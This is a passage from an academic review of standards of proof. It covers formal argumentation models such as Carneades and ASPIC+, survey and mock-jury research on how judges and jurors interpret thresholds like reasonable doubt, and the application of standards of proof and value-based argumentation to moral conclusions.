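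Calegari and Sartor describe two ways to handle the question of whether the court should also conclude that she ignored the guidelines. The court can accept that she was negligent and leave that question undecided, or it can extend the labels so that accepting her negligence commits it to accepting that she ignored the guidelines. The first option seems better, because a burden of persuasion can justify a ruling against her without being evidence of what she did.

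In some cases, Calegari and Sartor find no consistent way to complete the labels in their model. Suppose a party has the burden of proving that a witness is truthful, and the witness says that he is a liar. If he is truthful, it follows that he is a liar. The claim that he is truthful fails because an argument against it survives, but that argument relies on the claim that failed. Calegari and Sartor's model also has no graded standards of proof yet, although they think it can be extended to include them.

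### Translating Carneades into other systems

The rival systems have more in common than these disputes suggest. *Carneades and Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka and Gordon 2010) translated the 2009 version of Carneades into a generalization of Dung's theory in which every statement can have its own condition for acceptance. *Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (van Gijzel and Prakken 2012) translated it into Dung's original theory, which had been claimed to be impossible. Because ASPIC+ propagates ambiguity, the second translation had to add a separate step to each argument to represent whether the argument is applicable. Without that step, an argument that relies on a tied claim could still count against other claims, which it cannot do in Carneades.

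Both translations preserve the answers that Carneades gives, and both work for arguments that form a cycle. In Brewka and Gordon's example, someone plans to visit Greece unless they go to Italy, and Italy unless they go to Greece, because they cannot afford both. Each trip occurs in only one of the two consistent outcomes, so a person can accept either trip if they require a conclusion to hold in at least one outcome, but neither if they require it to hold in both.

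### Two proposals from 2026

In Dung's theory, a position normally has to answer every challenge with one consistent set of arguments. In *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) think this can be too demanding. In their example, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr. Green says he saw her leave by the east exit at the same time. Mrs. White replies that Mustard and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening, and Plum replies that Green and Mrs. White were with him in the study.

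Miss Scarlett's two replies contradict each other, so she cannot use both in one account, but the two accusations also contradict each other. Andrews and colleagues call a position tenable if its defender can answer each consistent line of attack, even if the answers don't fit together. In the full version, the two sides take turns adding arguments, may not take any back, and must both defend what they have said. Miss Scarlett's claim is tenable, but it would not be if she had no reply to either witness, even though the witnesses disagree.

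Andrews and colleagues want to model whether a position is plausible, not whether someone has proved it, and do not try to represent standards of proof directly. Tenability therefore suits an accused person, who only has to maintain a doubt, much better than a prosecutor. In this example, it also misses that a jury could reasonably believe Miss Scarlett was in the library, because Mustard and Green agree on that even though they disagree about the exit.

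The other proposal lets people reject an argument because they doubt it, even if they have no counterargument. In many models in Dung's tradition, people must accept any argument that nobody attacks. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) drop this requirement in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*. Suppose someone argues that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A listener who suspects that Alex knows nothing about violins may doubt that he said it, and can reject the argument until someone supports that premise.

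An audience in Carneades can already doubt a premise by not assuming it. Müller and colleagues add a limit on doubt. In the strong version of their rule, someone who accepts all the premises of an argument must also accept its conclusion, unless they accept something that undermines the inference. The weak version also exempts arguments that the person cannot defend against attack. For example, suppose Clara says that Anne-Sophie owns the violin, and Diego says that Hilary does. Under the weak version, but not the strong one, a listener can accept that Clara said this and suspend judgment about the owner.

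Both versions are close to Blair's view that people who accept an argument's premises and cannot defeat it should find its conclusion plausible. Both also have difficulty with the example of the fire crew outside the house with the empty drive. If nobody has noticed the radio, and the crew accepts that the drive is empty, it must accept that nobody is home unless it rejects the inference itself. The model has no weights or graded standards, so the crew cannot treat the argument as good but not good enough to justify skipping the search.

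### The same arguments, different answers

Van Gijzel and Prakken give a set of four arguments on which Carneades disagrees with a direct version in ASPIC+. Their example uses only letters, but a restaurant kitchen can illustrate it. A guest with a nut allergy asks whether the soup is safe, and the staff have these arguments:

- The recipe contains no nuts, so the soup is safe.
- The cook used nut oil, so the soup is not safe.
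- One waiter says he saw the cook pour nut oil, so the cook used it.
- Another waiter says he saw the cook pour only olive oil, so the cook did not use nut oil.

Everyone agrees on what the recipe lists and what the waiters say, gives each argument a weight of 0.5, and applies the preponderance standard throughout.

In Carneades, the waiters' reports balance, so "the cook used nut oil" is not acceptable. The argument from nut oil against the soup's safety needs that premise, so only the argument from the recipe counts, and "the soup is safe" is acceptable. The result would be the same if the argument from nut oil had a weight of 1 and the argument from the recipe had a weight of 0.1.

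In the direct ASPIC+ version, the doubt about the oil also puts the soup's safety in doubt, so neither "safe" nor "not safe" is acceptable. Calegari and Sartor's method can give a third answer. If the burden of persuasion is on whoever says the soup is safe, the argument for safety is "out" and the argument that it is not safe is "in".

The staff agree about the evidence, the weights and the standard, so the choice of model decides whether the recipe is enough to justify serving the soup. They could get a more cautious answer from Carneades by applying the scintilla standard to "the cook used nut oil". One waiter's report would then bring back the argument against the soup. That argument would tie with the recipe, so "the soup is safe" would no longer be acceptable. But someone would have to realize that a tie about the oil should not count in the soup's favor.

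## Whether people given the same standard decide alike

The kitchen staff agreed about the evidence, the weights and the standard, but the formal models still gave different results for the soup. Real judges and jurors rarely agree on so much. Two jurors told to convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt may differ on how confident that requires them to be. They may agree that it means about 90% confident but still convict someone they think is only 70% likely to be guilty. Or they may both apply the 90% threshold but disagree about how strong the evidence is.

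Jurors with very different standards can also reach the same verdict if the evidence is overwhelming. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether jurors agree on what a standard means, apply it consistently, and reach the same verdicts.

### What judges and jurors think the standards mean

The sociologist Rita Simon surveyed American judges by mail in the late 1960s, and about 350 replied. Simon and Mahan then put the same questions to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students (*Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, 1971). All three groups rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely it must be that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty. They also answered a similar question about the preponderance standard.

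Two later surveys asked judges for percentages. In 1982 C.M.A. McCauliff published answers from 195 federal judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports her results and adds a survey of 124 judges, mostly from state trial courts, conducted at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the average answers, with Simon and Mahan's figures converted to percentages.

| Group | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Preponderance |
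|---|---|---|
| Judges (Simon and Mahan) | 89% | 61% |
| Jurors (Simon and Mahan) | 79% | 77% |
| Students (Simon and Mahan) | 89% | 76% |
| Federal judges (McCauliff) | 90.3% | 56.0% |
| Mostly state judges (2016 survey) | 90.1% | 54.4% |

The judges' average for reasonable doubt barely changed in about forty years, but individual judges disagreed widely. In Simon's survey, 106 of the 347 judges who answered this question chose 10 out of 10, while 50 chose 7.5 or less. Taken literally as a probability, a threshold of 10 out of 10 would make almost every conviction impossible, so perhaps those judges were describing how sure they would want to feel. When Judge Weinstein polled the ten judges of his federal district for his opinion in *Fatico*, their answers ranged from 76% to 95%.

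The 2016 survey found a standard deviation of 7.0 points for reasonable doubt, so a typical answer was about that far from the average. Differences of this size matter near the top of the scale. A judge who convicts at 83% accepts a 17% risk that the defendant is innocent, while a judge who waits for 97% accepts only a 3% risk. If they chose these thresholds by weighing how bad each kind of error is, the first judge thinks a wrongful conviction is about 5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the second thinks it is about 32 times as bad.

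For preponderance, the standard deviation was 5.4 points. For clear and convincing evidence, the average was 73.4% and the standard deviation 10.6. The judges disagreed much more about standards they apply without a jury, before trial. "Reasonable articulable suspicion", which police need to stop someone briefly, had an average of 42.1% and a standard deviation of 22.5. The judges put probable cause, the standard for an arrest, at 49.7%, not far below preponderance, although the law treats probable cause as clearly weaker. The judges were a convenience sample, so their answers may not represent American judges in general.

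Jurors differed from judges most on preponderance. More than half of the judges in Simon's survey put it at 5.5, the first mark above the middle of the scale. The jurors' average was 7.7, and eight of the 69 wanted 10 out of 10 even in a civil case. Jurors' averages for the civil and criminal standards differed by only two percentage points, although the medians were further apart, at 7.5 and 8.6. Simon's judges had not expected this. Explaining why they opposed asking jurors for probabilities, they wrote that jurors "understand what the burdens of proof are intended to convey".

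All these figures come from asking people to state a standard as a number, so they do not show how the same people would decide a case.

### Whether the wording changes verdicts

Some experiments give everyone the same case and randomly vary the instructions on the standard of proof. In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and W. Clark Stanton had students act as jurors in mock trials. Changing the verbal definition of the standard had no effect on verdicts. When they defined the standards as 51%, 71% and 91%, fewer people found against the defendant as the number rose, as intended. Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, also found that definitions with numbers worked, alone or combined with legal wording, and that definitions without numbers did not.

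These results suggest that the students could apply a stricter standard once they knew how strict it was. But other experiments found that a verbal definition alone can affect decisions. In 1976 Norbert Kerr and colleagues told some of 645 students that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt, told others that it was a substantial doubt, and gave the rest no definition. The students told that essentially any doubt was enough were the least likely to convict. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and listed definitions of key legal terms among the factors that consistently affected decisions.

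An instruction can also weaken a standard without mentioning it. Some American judges finish their explanation of reasonable doubt by telling jurors to search for the truth. Cicchini and White (2016), in *Truth or Doubt*, gave 300 mock jurors the same criminal case. Of those who received a proper instruction on reasonable doubt, 16% convicted, compared with 29.6% of those told only to search for the truth. In this experiment and a follow-up, *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, adding "search for the truth" to a proper instruction also led to more convictions. This result makes sense because someone who tries to decide what most probably happened is applying something like the preponderance standard.

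Some courts don't define reasonable doubt because they consider the phrase self-explanatory. Cicchini and White tested this by giving mock jurors one of the three standards without a definition. *Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?* (The Legal Watchdog, 2018) reports that conviction rates did not differ significantly between the groups. With few exceptions, mock jurors acquitted when they put the state's share of the evidence below 60% and convicted when they put it above 65%.

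Cicchini and White conclude that jurors are willing to convict at about 65%, far below what judges expect. The figure should be read with some caution because it reflects the share of the evidence that favors one side, which is not the probability of guilt. Ninety percent of the evidence might favor the state while one solid alibi makes guilt very unlikely. Jurors may also have decided on a verdict first and then described the evidence to match.

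The largest recent experiment had more favorable results. In *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,468 people online. Each read one short scenario about a possible crime or a question in medicine, science or finance, with evidence whose strength varied from 20% to 100%. Some were given a definition of preponderance or reasonable doubt, and others had no instruction. They then decided, for example, whether the person had committed the crime. In a separate laboratory experiment, 72 people judged whether dots on a screen were moving together.

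The table shows the strength of evidence at which half of each group said yes. For the dots, strength means the percentage that moved together.

| Type of decision | No instruction | Preponderance | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55.1% | 60.7% | 82.6% |
| Medical, scientific or financial | 36.1% | 52.2% | 66.1% |
| Moving dots | 51.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

In every row, people were strictest under reasonable doubt and least strict without an instruction. This is good evidence that ordinary people can apply the standards in the right order, including when they are judging dots. But if the correct thresholds are just over 50% for preponderance and about 90% for reasonable doubt, people in the legal scenarios were too strict under preponderance and too lenient under reasonable doubt. They came closest to "more likely than not" when they had no instruction. Hartsough and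 colleagues suspect that the formal wording of the preponderance instruction makes people more cautious than the law intends.

Cicchini and White (2018) may have found no effect of the standard because they left the standards undefined and varied the strength of the evidence less systematically. If almost everyone finds a case very weak or very strong, people may reach the same verdicts under every standard even though they understand how the standards differ.

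In another experiment, Hartsough and colleagues tested whether people adjust their threshold to the stakes. They told participants what would follow from answering yes, such as a fine of $10,000 or $100,000, or a prison term. These consequences had almost no effect on the threshold, although people who rated them separately saw some as much worse than others. The legal threshold was higher than the medical one even when the same amount of money was at stake. The experiment gives little support for Lillquist's hope that jurors would adjust the criminal standard to the case in front of them.

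In Simon and Mahan's survey, by contrast, jurors wanted an average probability of 8.6 out of 10 to convict someone of murder and 7.4 for petty larceny. They saw a list of crimes and could compare them. Real jurors usually decide one case, as Hartsough and colleagues' participants did.

### A dispute over two words

In January 2023 a committee of Colorado judges replaced the state's model jury instruction on reasonable doubt. The old version described a doubt that would make reasonable people hesitate to act in matters of importance to themselves (Colorado Politics, 2025). The new version, published by the Colorado Judicial Branch, requires jurors to be "firmly convinced" of guilt and to acquit if they see a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. It adds that the prosecution must do more than prove that something is highly probable.

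Critics worried that jurors would acquit only if the defense had shown them such a possibility. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* tested five instructions on 896 Americans. The Colorado instruction produced the highest share of guilty verdicts, though the difference may have been due to chance. People who received it were significantly more confident of guilt than those who received the same text without the "real possibility" sentence. More than a third of participants thought that this sentence placed some burden of proof on the defense.

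Judges have disagreed about the instruction too. Six appeals judges took three different views of one phrase in it, Colorado Politics reported. Appeals judges in a 2026 case upheld the instruction and read "firmly convinced" as near certitude, according to Colorado Lawyer's summary, *People v. Simms*. In another case, *Alexis Teran-Sanchez v. People of the State of Colorado*, the defendant's lawyers asked the Colorado Supreme Court to consider evidence of how jurors read the words (Partridge, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). The court scheduled argument for April 16 (Colorado Supreme Court, 2026).

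The lawyers' request seems reasonable. A court can settle what "firmly convinced" means in law, but jurors do not read its opinion. If a third of them misunderstand who has the burden of proof, a correct legal interpretation does not help the defendant.

### Whether people have a stable threshold

*The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) compares what judges say about a standard with what they do. In Switzerland, a judge in a civil case must normally be fully convinced of a claim, and legal commentators who give a number put this above 90%. The paper measures the threshold in three ways.

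He first asked 160 judges and judicial clerks in Berne and Zurich how convinced they had to be. Their median answer was 91%, but answers ranged from 51% to 100%.

He then calculated what the threshold should be if courts wanted to limit the harm from mistakes. At a seminar, 47 judges, clerks and conciliation officers imagined that they had 100,000 francs to spend on preventing the possible outcomes of a lawsuit over a loan. Most spent half on preventing a wrong verdict for the lender and half on preventing a wrong verdict for the borrower. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be about 50%, and the average of all their answers gave 51%.

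Finally, Schweizer studied decisions by having the 160 judges and clerks read about a man who said he had lent a friend 20,000 francs. There was no contract, but someone had paid that amount into the friend's account at the time, and witnesses had heard talk of a loan. Participants stated how convinced they were and whether they would order repayment. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of members of the German public, so he combined the two groups. A participant who was 63% convinced was as likely to order repayment as to refuse it.

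The 91% and 51% figures may be consistent, because a judge can consider both mistakes equally bad and still follow a law that demands near certainty. The 91% is harder to reconcile with the 63%. Part of the explanation is probably that judges gave the textbook answer when asked directly, as Schweizer had expected. Another part may be that people are bad at putting a number on how convinced they are, so a judge who feels fully convinced might write down 75%.

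Schweizer also showed the judges and clerks three definitions and asked which one described full conviction. Of the 160, 42 chose the wrong one, and nearly all of these picked the next weaker standard. But the numerical threshold these 42 stated was, on average, no lower than that of their colleagues who chose correctly.

In 2008, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared three ways of measuring a person's threshold for reasonable doubt, using all three on the same group of people. She asked them for it directly, calculated it from how good or bad they considered each possible verdict, and used a new method that treats the phrase as vague. In the new method, people indicate how well different probabilities fit the phrase instead of naming a single cutoff, so 85% might fit it partly and 95% fully.

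The three methods gave significantly different thresholds, and someone who looked strict by one method was no more likely than anyone else to look strict by another. If each person had one precise threshold in mind and all three methods measured it well, the results should have agreed.

People may still have a threshold despite Dhami's result. The calculation from costs may measure a person's values rather than the rule they follow, as it seems to have done with the Swiss judges. All three measures also predicted verdicts equally well, so none was clearly wrong. In a second experiment, changing the judge's instructions changed only the thresholds that people stated directly. This is a problem for any study that asks people for a number and assumes that their verdicts will follow it.

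The new method also showed that the same person accepted a range of probabilities as beyond a reasonable doubt. The most natural reading of all the results may be that people know the criminal standard is much stricter than the civil one but have no exact point at which proof becomes sufficient. Within that range, other influences can decide the case. Hartsough and colleagues note that people who convict tend to give a lower probability as the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt than people who acquit, so some may choose a verdict first and adjust the standard to fit.

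### Same standard, same evidence, different verdicts

Simon and Mahan played a recorded homicide trial to their jurors, who then deliberated for about half an hour. Of ten juries, five acquitted the defendant, one convicted him and four could not agree. None of the fourteen student juries convicted, but three could not agree. With more time, some of the divided juries might have reached a verdict, but the jurors had also been divided individually. Before deliberating, 51% of the jurors who gave a verdict first and then a probability of guilt voted guilty. Among those who gave the probability first, 38% did. (With so few jurors, that difference could easily be chance, and Schweizer found that the order of the two questions had no effect.)

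The judges and clerks in Schweizer's study seem to have disagreed mainly about what the evidence showed, although disagreement like this is often blamed on the standard. Of those who considered the lender's claim, 62 ordered repayment and 25 refused. Those who ordered it were on average 84% convinced that he had made the loan, and those who refused were 58% convinced. But people who granted a claim and people who denied one stated almost the same threshold, at 87% and 90%. A more precise standard would not have removed the disagreement about what the deposit and the witnesses showed.

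In other cases, people agree about what happened but disagree about whether the evidence is enough. *3D-printed models in the courtroom* recorded the deliberations of four small mock juries, two of which convicted and two of which acquitted. In one of the juries that acquitted, every juror believed the defendant was guilty, and one said they had gone against their natural instincts. The jurors who convicted also believed she was guilty, and considered it proved. The study examined how jurors respond to models of human bones and was not designed to compare verdicts, but it shows that people can separate their belief that a defendant is guilty from whether the prosecution has proved it, and still disagree about how much evidence proof requires.

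Jurors can also agree on verdicts without understanding the standard in the same way. In Cicchini and White's experiment, 16% of properly instructed mock jurors convicted, so two picked at random would agree about 73% of the time. Among those told to search for the truth, 29.6% convicted, and two of them would agree about 58% of the time. The proper instruction may have increased agreement by moving the threshold above what most jurors thought the evidence showed, without making their understanding of the standard more similar. With stronger evidence, the same instruction could have divided them more evenly.

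### Whether to give jurors a number

Since percentages worked in Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment when words did not, courts could try to reduce disagreement by telling jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt means, say, 90% certainty, but American courts have generally refused to do this. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada judge had told jurors that on a scale from zero to ten, the civil standard was a little over five and reasonable doubt about seven and a half. The Nevada Supreme Court overturned the conviction. In a passage quoted in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), the court called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warned that numbers might lower the prosecution's burden and confuse jurors.

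The first warning was right about that trial, because seven and a half is well below what most judges say they require. But the objection is to the number the judge chose, and 95% would probably have raised the burden for many jurors. In a 1996 experiment with 480 adults in six-person juries, Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick found that people put the prosecution's burden at an average of only 61% after hearing verbal instructions. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick were also concerned that jurors convicted on weak evidence.

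Courts have other reasons to avoid numerical standards. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help with investments, gambling and science but are unlikely to help a jury. More than 90% of the judges in Simon's survey opposed basing verdicts on jurors' probability estimates, partly because they thought percentages could not capture everything that bears on guilt. This objection is serious because a threshold of 90% is useful only to someone who can tell whether the evidence reaches it, and jurors have no formula for how many points to take off for a nervous witness.

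In 2004, the District of Columbia's highest local court reversed a finding of guilt in *In re As.H.*, where the only evidence against a boy was a robbery victim's identification. She had rated her certainty as seven or eight out of ten, and the court reversed partly because Simon and Mahan's judges had wanted a higher probability than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". The result may well have been right, but the comparison was doubtful, because a witness's confidence in her memory is not the probability that the defendant is guilty and may not match how reliable she is.

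Supporters of numerical standards reply that vague words are unfair. Pi and colleagues point out that one defendant may go to prison and another go free on nearly identical facts, only because their jurors understood reasonable doubt differently. Harry Saunders argued in 2005 that this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He trained 130 college-educated business professionals in probability and then asked them what the standard meant, and their answers ranged from 50% to 99.9%. Judge Weinstein has also defended quantification as a way to apply a rule more uniformly, though he concedes that the percentage a court chooses is somewhat arbitrary.

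A standard could also give a number alongside its words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but the 556 members of the public whom researchers asked typically took it to mean 65% to 75%. The researchers found that readers understood best when they saw both the phrase and the number. *Determinations of mental retardation*, an experiment with 139 students, found that both the standard and whether it included a number affected whether mock jurors thought a defendant had an intellectual disability.

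Two Canadian theses suggest that stating the standard of proof as a number does not ensure that people apply it. In *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, Lariviere (2015) found that people set aside the civil standard even when both it and the evidence were clear and precise. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) gave 67 law students a civil case in which the statistical evidence put the probability that the defendant was liable at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. Stating the standard as 51% did not solve the problem Lariviere found.

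Both theses count it as a mistake to let the defendant win when the probability is above the threshold. But the evidence in McKinlay's case was probabilistic, like the market shares in Blue Bus, where most people think the plaintiff should lose even at 80%. Some of the law students may have understood the number and still thought that a probability was not enough.

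## Applying a standard of proof to a moral conclusion

The jurors in these experiments had to decide what someone had done. A moral dispute can continue after everyone agrees about that. Two sisters may agree that their brother lied to their dying mother about his divorce but disagree about whether the lie was wrong. It isn't obvious that a standard of proof can help with that disagreement.

Courts already decide what the law is, which is not plainly a question about what happened. They seldom state a standard of proof for such questions, and some legal scholars think they should.

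### Proving what the law is

The law professor Gary Lawson, in *Linguistics and Legal Epistemology*, compares two lawsuits. In the first, the price in a contract depends on whether the public generally understands a phrase in a certain way. In the second, the same phrase is in a statute, and the judge thinks public understanding helps determine what a statute means. A linguist could give the same testimony in both cases. Lawson expects a court to hear it in the first but almost certainly not in the second, because American courts treat the meaning of a statute as a question of law.

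Lawson considers this a mistake. He argues that under almost any theory of interpretation, a claim about the law comes down to claims of fact, such as what the public understood, what the lawmakers intended or what a policy would achieve. It is reasonable to ask anyone who makes a factual claim what they counted as evidence, how heavily they weighed it and how much they required. His later book adds two more elements of proof: burdens of proof and "principles of closure", according to Boston University School of Law's *Distinguished Legal Scholars Discuss Evidence of the Law*.

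His best evidence that courts could work this way is how they treat foreign law. When a lawsuit depends on another country's law, American courts assign a burden of proof, apply the usual standards for facts and hear experts. A few jurisdictions also require the government in criminal cases to prove its reading of the law beyond a reasonable doubt.

Most courts separate questions of fact from questions of law. In *Microsoft v. i4i*, the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to prove a patent invalid. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, wrote separately to emphasize that this standard applies to questions of fact, not questions of law (Oyez, 2010).

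The separation has a practical justification. Suppose a statute bans vehicles from a park, and a judge is 60% confident that "vehicle" includes electric scooters. If the standard for facts also applied to the law, the ban would cover scooters in a civil suit but not in a prosecution. A defender of Lawson could reply that the prosecution would only have failed to prove its reading of the statute, just as an acquittal only means that guilt was not proved. But people who want to ride scooters through the park need to know whether the law allows it, and they could not learn this from the two verdicts, even if the verdicts are compatible.

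The lawyer Enrique Schaerer avoids most of this problem by proposing a standard that depends on the type of law rather than the type of lawsuit. He would have judges require at least a preponderance of the evidence for a reading of a statute, and clear and convincing evidence for a reading of the constitution, because voters cannot easily undo a constitutional ruling. He rejects a reasonable doubt standard because it would let courts say very little about what a constitution means. He wants judges to use these standards only as rules of thumb.

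Lawson's reduction of law to fact does not fully extend to morality. He considers the view that a statute means whatever it should mean under some moral theory, and replies that the content of the theory, and how well a reading fits it, are still questions of fact. A court could therefore ask for proof that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, would consider a certain animal trap cruel. That proof would not settle whether utilitarianism is right, which people in a moral dispute often disagree about. Still, anyone who concludes that an act is wrong has counted some considerations and not others, given them some importance, and found them sufficient, so it is fair to ask Lawson's three questions about that conclusion too.

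### Mistakes that nobody can count

Courts sometimes discover their mistakes, for instance when a DNA test clears a prisoner, but moral verdicts have no agreed check. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee rules that it is wrong to pay people to join a drug trial. If the participants later suffer less than the committee expected, that corrects one of its factual premises. If most people later conclude that the ruling was mistaken, they do so through more moral reasoning, and someone who still agrees with the committee can say that the later judgment is mistaken.

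In *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), the law professor Lawrence Solum distinguishes what he calls risk, where people can estimate how probable the possible outcomes are, from ignorance, where they can't. He illustrates the difference with two cases of destroyed evidence.

In Solum's first case, a mother has told friends that she left everything to one of her two sons. After her death, a servant sees one son, Tom, read the will and burn it. Without a will, the sons would share the estate equally. Tom probably burned the will because it favored his brother, so a court that rules for the brother is probably right. In the second case, a company shreds its files under a routine policy a few days before a rival sues it. The shredding is no evidence of what the files contained. Solum concludes that wherever a court places the burden of proof, it cannot know how likely it is to be wrong, so it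 cannot justify its choice as the one that minimizes mistakes. It needs another reason, such as discouraging companies from destroying evidence or treating the two sides fairly.

Moral verdicts resemble the second case more than the first. A person can still be more or less confident that an act is wrong, and can compare that confidence with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be. But nobody can check how often such confidence is right, and deciding how much worse one error is than the other is itself a moral judgment. People who disagree about a practice may well disagree about that judgment too.

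If someone with no idea how confident to be starts by treating all the possibilities as equally probable, the starting probabilities depend on how they list the possibilities. Solum shows this with an example about ice cream that may be too cold, and the same is true of moral claims. The probability that an act is wrong starts at one half if the listed possibilities are "wrong" and "not wrong", but at one third if they are "wrong", "merely permissible" and "required".

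A standard of proof for moral conclusions can reflect how cautious people want to be, but they can't adjust it based on its results. They have to defend it on other grounds, for example that nobody should be blamed because of a weak argument.

### What the weight of a moral argument measures

The weights in Carneades are not probabilities, but that doesn't settle what the weight of a moral argument measures. It could be someone's credence in a moral claim (how confident they are that it is true), the strength of a reason (how much it counts if it is a good one), or how far an audience accepts the argument.

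These can differ greatly. Suppose Nadia promised her dying father that she would keep his stamp collection, and now she wants to sell it to free some shelf space. She is only 40% confident that promises to the dead still bind anyone, but if they do, she thinks breaking this one would be serious. She is almost certain that saving shelf space is a reason to sell, but a trivial one. Of her 20 relatives, 14 are convinced by the argument from the promise and 7 by the argument from shelf space, with some convinced by both. The table applies the thresholds from the earlier examples (α = 0.6, β = γ = 0.3) to the claim that selling the stamps is wrong.

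| What the weight measures | Promise | Shelf space | Strictest standard the claim meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's credence | 0.40 | 0.95 | Scintilla of evidence |
| Strength of the reason | 0.90 | 0.10 | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Share of relatives convinced | 0.70 | 0.35 | Clear and convincing evidence |

A threshold also means something different in each row. A threshold for credence limits how much doubt about morality someone may have and still accept the conclusion. A threshold for strength sets how far the reasons against an act must outweigh the reasons for it before the act counts as wrong. A threshold for acceptance works like the majority needed to pass a vote.

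A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Realists can easily make sense of credence, since there is a truth to be more or less confident about. They can also hold that reasons have real strengths that people may misjudge, so all 20 relatives could be wrong if they dismissed the promise. For a realist, acceptance is at best evidence, and better evidence if the relatives thought about the question carefully and separately.

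Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval. They can read the strength of a reason as how much someone cares about it, but credence is harder for them to explain, because disapproval is not true or false. They might describe credence as how settled the attitude is. Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to the outlook of a person or group. On their view, acceptance by the right group comes close to making a claim true, but it is difficult to say which group is the right one. Error theorists hold that every claim that something is wrong is false. They would give each such claim a credence of 0, so if weights measured credence in the conclusion, no such claim could meet even the preponderance standard.

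Gordon and Walton define a weight as how strong an audience finds an argument, which combines strength with acceptance. Realists and most anti-realists could both use such weights. But if two audiences gave the same argument different weights, only realists would have to think that at least one audience had made a mistake.

For moral arguments, strength seems the most useful of the three, because an argument can be weak even if nobody doubts it. Doubt about a moral principle can then affect whether the principle meets the standard set for it as a premise. But if the premise that promises to the dead are binding has to be more likely than not, it fails for Nadia, and the argument from the promise counts for nothing. Many people would think that a 40% chance of doing something seriously wrong should still count against selling the stamps.

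### Ranking values instead of weighing arguments

People who can't assign a number to an argument's strength may still be able to say which of two values matters more to them. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon built a model on this idea, extending Dung's theory of which arguments defeat which others. In his *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, one person argues for a higher income tax because it promotes equality, and another argues against it because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point, but they disagree because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

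In the model, each argument promotes one value, and each audience has its own ranking of the values. An attack defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack always succeeds.

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, applies this to a case from moral and legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He is about to fall into a coma, so he enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic and is not at home, and uses some of hers. The first three of these arguments come from the philosopher Jules Coleman and the fourth from the legal scholar George Christie:

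- **A (life):** Hal may take the insulin, because people may use someone else's property to save their own lives.
- **B (property):** It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights. This attacks A.
- **C (property):** If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks B.
- **D (life):** Hal doesn't have to pay. Nobody should die for being poor, so he could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay, and he should have no greater duty because he can. This attacks C.

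With two values, there are two possible rankings.

| Argument | Audience that puts life first | Audience that puts property first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted, because the attack from B fails | Accepted, because C defeats B |
| B | Accepted, because D defeats C | Rejected, because C defeats it |
| C | Rejected, because D defeats it | Accepted, because the attack from D fails |
| D | Accepted, because nothing attacks it | Accepted, because nothing attacks it |

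Both audiences conclude that Hal may take the insulin, although for different reasons. They disagree about whether he has to pay for it. The audience that puts property first accepts D, but that does not settle the question for them because they rank C above D. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it, as with A and D, and "subjectively acceptable" if only some do, as with B and C.

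Someone could object that Hal puts Carla's life at risk by using her insulin. This objection promotes life, so it defeats A for the audience that puts life first. Bench-Capon lets C answer the objection, since proper compensation would remove the danger, but that answer works only for the audience that puts property first. Oddly, the argument for saving Hal's life now succeeds only with people who rank life second. If Carla has plenty of insulin, the objection fails for everyone, because Bench-Capon has every audience rank facts above values. He considers it wishful thinking to deny a fact because of one's values.

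Acceptability to every audience could itself serve as a demanding standard for moral conclusions, without weights or thresholds. But whether a conclusion meets it depends on which arguments people have thought of, as the objection about Carla's safety shows. The standard also works best when there are few values. Five values can be ranked in 120 ways, and if every argument promoted a different value, any argument with an attacker would be rejected by at least one audience. A ranking also ignores how much is at stake. An audience that ranks life above property has to let an argument about a tiny risk to one person defeat an argument about the loss of a whole town's homes.

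A realist would also object to the word "objectively", because every audience could share the same mistake. Drawing on the philosopher John Searle, Atkinson and Bench-Capon take a different view of disagreement about values in *Value-based Argumentation*. On their view, people try to fit their beliefs to the one world that exists, so a question of fact has a right answer. When people decide what to do, they try to fit the world to what they want, and perfectly rational people can want different things. Their examples range from preferring vanilla ice cream over chocolate to preferring equality over economic growth.

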